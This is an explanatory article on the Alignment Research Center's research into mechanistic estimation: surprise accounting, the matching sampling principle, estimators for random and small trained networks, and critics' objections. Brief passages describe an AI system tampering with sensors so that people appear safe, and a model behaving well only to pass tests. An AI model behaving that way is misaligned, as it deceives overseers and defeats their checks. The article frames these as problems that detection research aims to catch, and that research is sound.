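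This repair works for patterns that form by chance while the model runs. For structure that training has put into the weights, the argument still depends on updating the explanation step by step. Christiano presents the bound as a conjecture and says he knows of no clear counterexample. The proofs that circuit discovery is intractable in the worst case don't refute it, because ARC doesn't need the smallest explanation and compares the compute needed for the search with the compute used to train the network.

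### Telling two causes apart

Christiano argues that developers might face a more basic problem if the search for explanations turned out to be intractable. Suppose a system chooses actions that it predicts will make people appear safe on camera. Some of these actions protect people, and others tamper with the sensors. *Tractability of discrimination* is the conjecture that a program can efficiently find a way to tell the two kinds apart. If the conjecture is false, developers couldn't train a tampering detector even with perfect labels for every situation.

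A program might be able to tell two causes apart without explaining either. Still, Christiano thought an argument for discrimination would more likely than not lead to a similar argument for explanation. In 2022 he had no strong argument for either conjecture in the worst case, and no compelling counterexample to either.

Christiano takes one test case from number theory. A simple test for prime numbers checks whether aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. A prime n passes for every a that is not a multiple of n. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, also passes for every a that shares no factor with it. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons. Mathematicians have found better tests that rule out numbers like 561, and Christiano asks whether a program could derive such a test mechanically from the simple one.

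### Scoring an explanation in bits

The first step of the argument requires a formal definition of an explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) rejects mathematical proof as a way to explain large networks. A proof has to allow for every way in which a network's parts might interact, including interactions that have no real effect on the behaviour, and these allowances add up until the proof guarantees very little. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although the digits look random.

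ARC proposes *heuristic explanations* instead. These produce a best guess by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone has identified a relation between them. For example, the best guess for the fraction of π's decimal digits that are zero is one tenth. If someone later finds a pattern in the digits, the guess changes.

To score such explanations, ARC uses *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, and the score, which should be low, is

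total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the coincidences that the explanation has to include. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

| What the explanation mentions | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
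|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each "true" output is as surprising as the result of a fair coin toss, so 256 outputs give 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the total to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106.25 bits. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total at first, because describing it takes almost as many bits as it saves. The last observation is that every AND gate in the top half of the circuit matches an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. Combined with the pattern of NOT gates, this shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is always true.

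The search formula for explanations includes a penalty β on complexity, which someone had to choose. Surprise accounting removes that choice because it measures both terms in bits. The search can stop once the total surprise has fallen to the number of bits of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour, since there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC planned to give an explanation adjustable parameters and use gradient descent to minimise its total surprise during the model's training.

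### Three rare conditions

In 2025, ARC turned to a more practical score, which measures whether an explanation lets a program estimate a model's average behaviour at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same compute. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that the aim is to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose a detector assigns each output a 1 if it is catastrophic and a 0 otherwise. A developer could train the model to lower the average of these values, but random queries are unlikely to reveal a catastrophe unless the developer runs an enormous number of them.

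ARC illustrates how structure could help. Suppose that the detector gives a 1 only if three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling catastrophes directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. A program that uses the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately with about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. These are minimum figures, because a million samples would contain each condition only about once. With 100 million samples per condition, the error in the product would be about 17%, while direct sampling would need over 10¹⁹ samples for the same precision.

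The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third conditions always held whenever the first did, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹². An explanation used for this purpose therefore has to describe correctly how the conditions are related, which sampling each condition separately would not show.

### The matching sampling principle

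ARC's general conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. It uses these symbols:

- M is an architecture and θ its parameters, so M_θ is one particular network. It outputs a number and can include the catastrophe detector.
- The input has two random parts, c and x. The *context* c sets the question, and x is the part over which the program has to find the average output. For instance, c might be the topic of a conversation and x everything else in it.
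- π is the explanation. Its size can be at most a constant multiple of the size of θ.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate but allows more time.
- G is the estimator, a program that receives θ, π, c and ε and returns a number.

The principle states that every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π, such that three conditions hold for every ε > 0. First, G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times. Second, its error satisfies

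average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of σ²(c),

where μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of M_θ(c, x) over all x. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling with 1/ε² samples. If ε = 0.01, sampling would use 10,000 runs. For a network that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise in every context, σ² is 0.25, and G's typical error could be at most 0.01 × 0.5, or half a percentage point.

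The third condition is that G must be *mechanistic*, meaning it derives its estimate from the network's structure and doesn't assume that the inputs it has tried are representative. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs and π gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0. G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling program would estimate the average as 1. But G has no structural reason to expect the same output on the other 924 inputs, so it must still use an average of 0 for those, which makes its overall estimate 100/1,024, or about 0.1. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists, and G may estimate 1 once it has that explanation.

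ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". In a 2026 overview for ARC, ARC researcher Michael Winer admits that his readers won't fully understand the concept either. He adds that an estimator may use randomness to decide which parts of a network to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest are similar to those parts.

A first version of the principle had no context c, so π could contain the right answer and G could copy it. Adding c closes this loophole because π would need a separate answer for each value of c. A 50-bit context has about 10¹⁵ possible values, so a table of all the answers would be about a thousand times as long as the parameter list of a trillion-parameter network.

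### Why an estimator might keep up with sampling

ARC argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 for 49% of inputs, although a quick calculation gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Given an explanation that the other 90 bits can be ignored, G runs the circuit once for each of the 1,024 combinations and gets the exact answer.

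Understanding helps less when time is short. If G can run the circuit only 512 times, it has to guess 50% for the other 512 combinations, and its expected squared error is about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples. The principle therefore guarantees only that an estimator can match sampling in every case. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling even on the least favourable networks would do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

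### Training and explaining together

The principle states only that an explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into the parameters θ = T(s). The seed includes the random starting weights and the random order of the training data. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation π = E(s). For every T, the principle now requires an E with

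Time(E) ≤ constant × Time(T).

The accuracy condition is the same, except that it now averages over seeds as well as contexts. E follows the training and adds to the explanation as the network gains structure. If E takes as long as T, the total compute doubles. ARC considers this increase small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. Under the principle, researchers still have to find a suitable E for each T.

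There is also a theoretical reason to start before training ends. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond its outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished network would not reveal its structure, but an explaining algorithm that had tracked the structure as it formed could still describe it. Winer thinks a method that has to work against an adversary must therefore monitor training. The argument does not show that ordinary training scrambles networks this badly.

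In Christiano's 2022 argument, a program was supposed to verify explanations and use the results to guide the search. In the 2025 version, G doesn't have to verify π, because the accuracy condition already guarantees good estimates on average over training runs. This guarantee depends on finding an E that meets the condition, which researchers would have to establish by proof or by testing E on many training runs. If explanations had to be verifiable, ARC would allow G more time by a factor of the size of θ, which for a trillion parameters would make G too slow to be useful in practice.

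People would not be able to read the explanation, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and only G would use it. ARC contrasts this with almost all other interpretability research, which aims to help people partially understand models.

### Random networks

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron with random weights when its inputs come from a normal distribution. The method never runs the network on any input.

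It works out how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a neuron computes z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then z has variance 3² + 4² = 25 and standard deviation 5, and the neuron's average output is exactly

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995.

Sampling 10,000 inputs would estimate the same figure with a standard error of about 0.03. The next layer is harder because its inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. The method tracks their *cumulants*, statistics that include means, variances, covariances and measures of how three or more activations vary together. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's post, calls this cumulant propagation.

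The number of cumulants grows quickly with their order, so the program can compute only the low-order ones. In ARC's 2025 outline of the method, it computes cumulants up to order d, the largest whole number for which nᵈ is below 1/ε², where n is the number of neurons in a layer. With n = 256 and a budget equivalent to 100,000 samples (1/ε² = 100,000), d is 2, which covers means, variances and covariances. Including third-order cumulants would require a budget equivalent to about 17 million samples.

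For networks of a fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best method reaches a similar accuracy in time proportional to n/ε², so its advantage grows with the network's width, n. This guarantee holds on average over random weights and for sufficiently wide networks, and the method works less well on deeper networks. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's best methods beat sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. However, they often took longer than sampling on real hardware, for which ARC had not optimised them.

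The results for rare events are more relevant to catastrophes. Using about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30%. If N is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million inputs, and sampling would miss it 99% of the time and give an estimate of zero. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one, which worked, but not better than ordinary training.

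These networks have no learned structure, so the estimator needs no explanation and π is empty. The results support the claim that a program can compete with sampling when there is nothing to explain, but they don't test whether it can find an explanation during training. ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which would update the explanation after each step of training, to be much harder.

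### Small trained networks

In a trained network, complicated relations between many activations can matter more than the simple ones that the method tracks. ARC first tried to solve this problem for networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last layer of weights. In 2025 ARC had a way to store the necessary information in π and thought that an algorithm could learn it alongside training. ARC had only partly solved how to compute the average output from that information.

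ARC has also studied small trained networks by hand. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple tasks. Three of them read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Full understanding, and an estimate far cheaper than sampling |
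| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding, and an estimate roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, and no estimate that competes with sampling |

For the smallest model, the researchers showed that the difference between its two outputs has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different positive values of a₀ and a₁ in each of six regions. In four regions, comparing the two values is enough to show that the model is right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they differ by only about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits, which is plausibly as much optimisation as training applied.

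The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so checking every one soon becomes impossible. For the 432-parameter model, the team therefore looked for features, and worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons compute. Some of them track the largest number so far with one position left out. The team used this idea to build its own network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have dense connections that the team couldn't interpret, and the errors in its approximations grew.

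ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if an estimate matched sampling on this model, which has fewer than a millionth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. People also did most of the work on all three models. For learned structure, the parallel search that Christiano proposed in 2022 is still only a plan. Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

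ARC's best guess is that the explanation should describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution than the one used to initialize them. An estimator that works for typical draws could then work for the trained network too. ARC doubts that the idea will work in exactly this form. For example, a network could begin by computing a scrambled function of its own weights, and a good description of the weights might not describe the result.

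### Which facts need an explanation

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a series of objections after he left. ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the obstacles to its plans. His greatest concern is facts that a model has learned from data. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network could explain why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to include such facts without giving reasons for them. But if it also includes "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as an unexplained fact, it will miss a model that behaves well only in order to pass tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

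He also objects that the search might look for the wrong things. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A score that rewards deeper explanations would push the search to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used. The search could then run out of compute before it reached the parts of the model that matter for safety. This undermines Christiano's bound on the compute required, since finding explanations that the model doesn't encode could take far more compute than training the model.

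His third objection is that explaining a model's success can require facts about the world outside the model. If a model solves problems with a calculator or a search engine, the explanation has to cover why those tools work, and analyzing the weights can't reveal everything on the internet. ARC answered at the time that the explanation should contain as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi replied that ARC wants to explain what the model actually does, which can differ from what the model represents about itself. An ARC researcher later agreed in the discussion that no realistic application could avoid the problem of learned facts.

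A longer reply appeared in the same discussion in 2026, very probably written by Christiano, as its writer had recently returned to ARC. In answer to the first objection, he says that ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone and accepts as plain facts only regularities in data from an unknown source. For example, ARC might have treated the value of a queen in chess as a plain fact in 2025, but it now wants to derive how much losing a queen lowers a model's chance of winning against a particular opponent, more accurately than it could by playing out games.

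On the second objection, the reply argues that ARC no longer needs to decide which parts of a computation deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of about the same size, which should help answer typical questions about it. The estimator would spend more time on unimportant details when a question required it. This target is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised but, as the writer concedes, also more ambitious, because a single explanation has to cover all of a model's learned structure.

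The problem of effort remains for real-world data, where something has to determine which facts an explanation should include. In the reply, the writer proposes learning these facts by gradient descent, as the model does, and preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up very few of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search that prefers simple facts should not accept it without an explanation. The writer has not tested this and wants to explain networks in purely computational settings first.

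Winer argues for treating data and model differently because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, while nothing has optimised the outside world in that way. Samples are therefore a safer guide to the world than to the model. Combining samples with a calculation can also give a more accurate estimate than averaging the model's outputs. Suppose that inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean m, and that the model outputs x² for an input x. If the true mean is 1, averaging the outputs for T samples gives an expected squared error of 6/T. Estimating m from the same samples and calculating m² + 1 gives about 4/T when T is large. Real data don't follow such a simple distribution, and ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan.

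### The odds of success

*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's new executive director, again very probably Christiano, reduces the plan to two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of this kind. Matolcsi is less convinced and points to the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with 1s and −1s, whose rows are all at right angles to one another. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for why it should be.

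The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. People have both found and explained mathematical phenomena by hand, so gradient descent might be able to explain what it has found. The executive director thinks this is less likely than not, and puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi puts the chance that the full plan works at close to zero. If the plan fails, the executive director thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. The 432-parameter model is one early test of the second bet, but only if an algorithm rather than a team of researchers finds the explanation.
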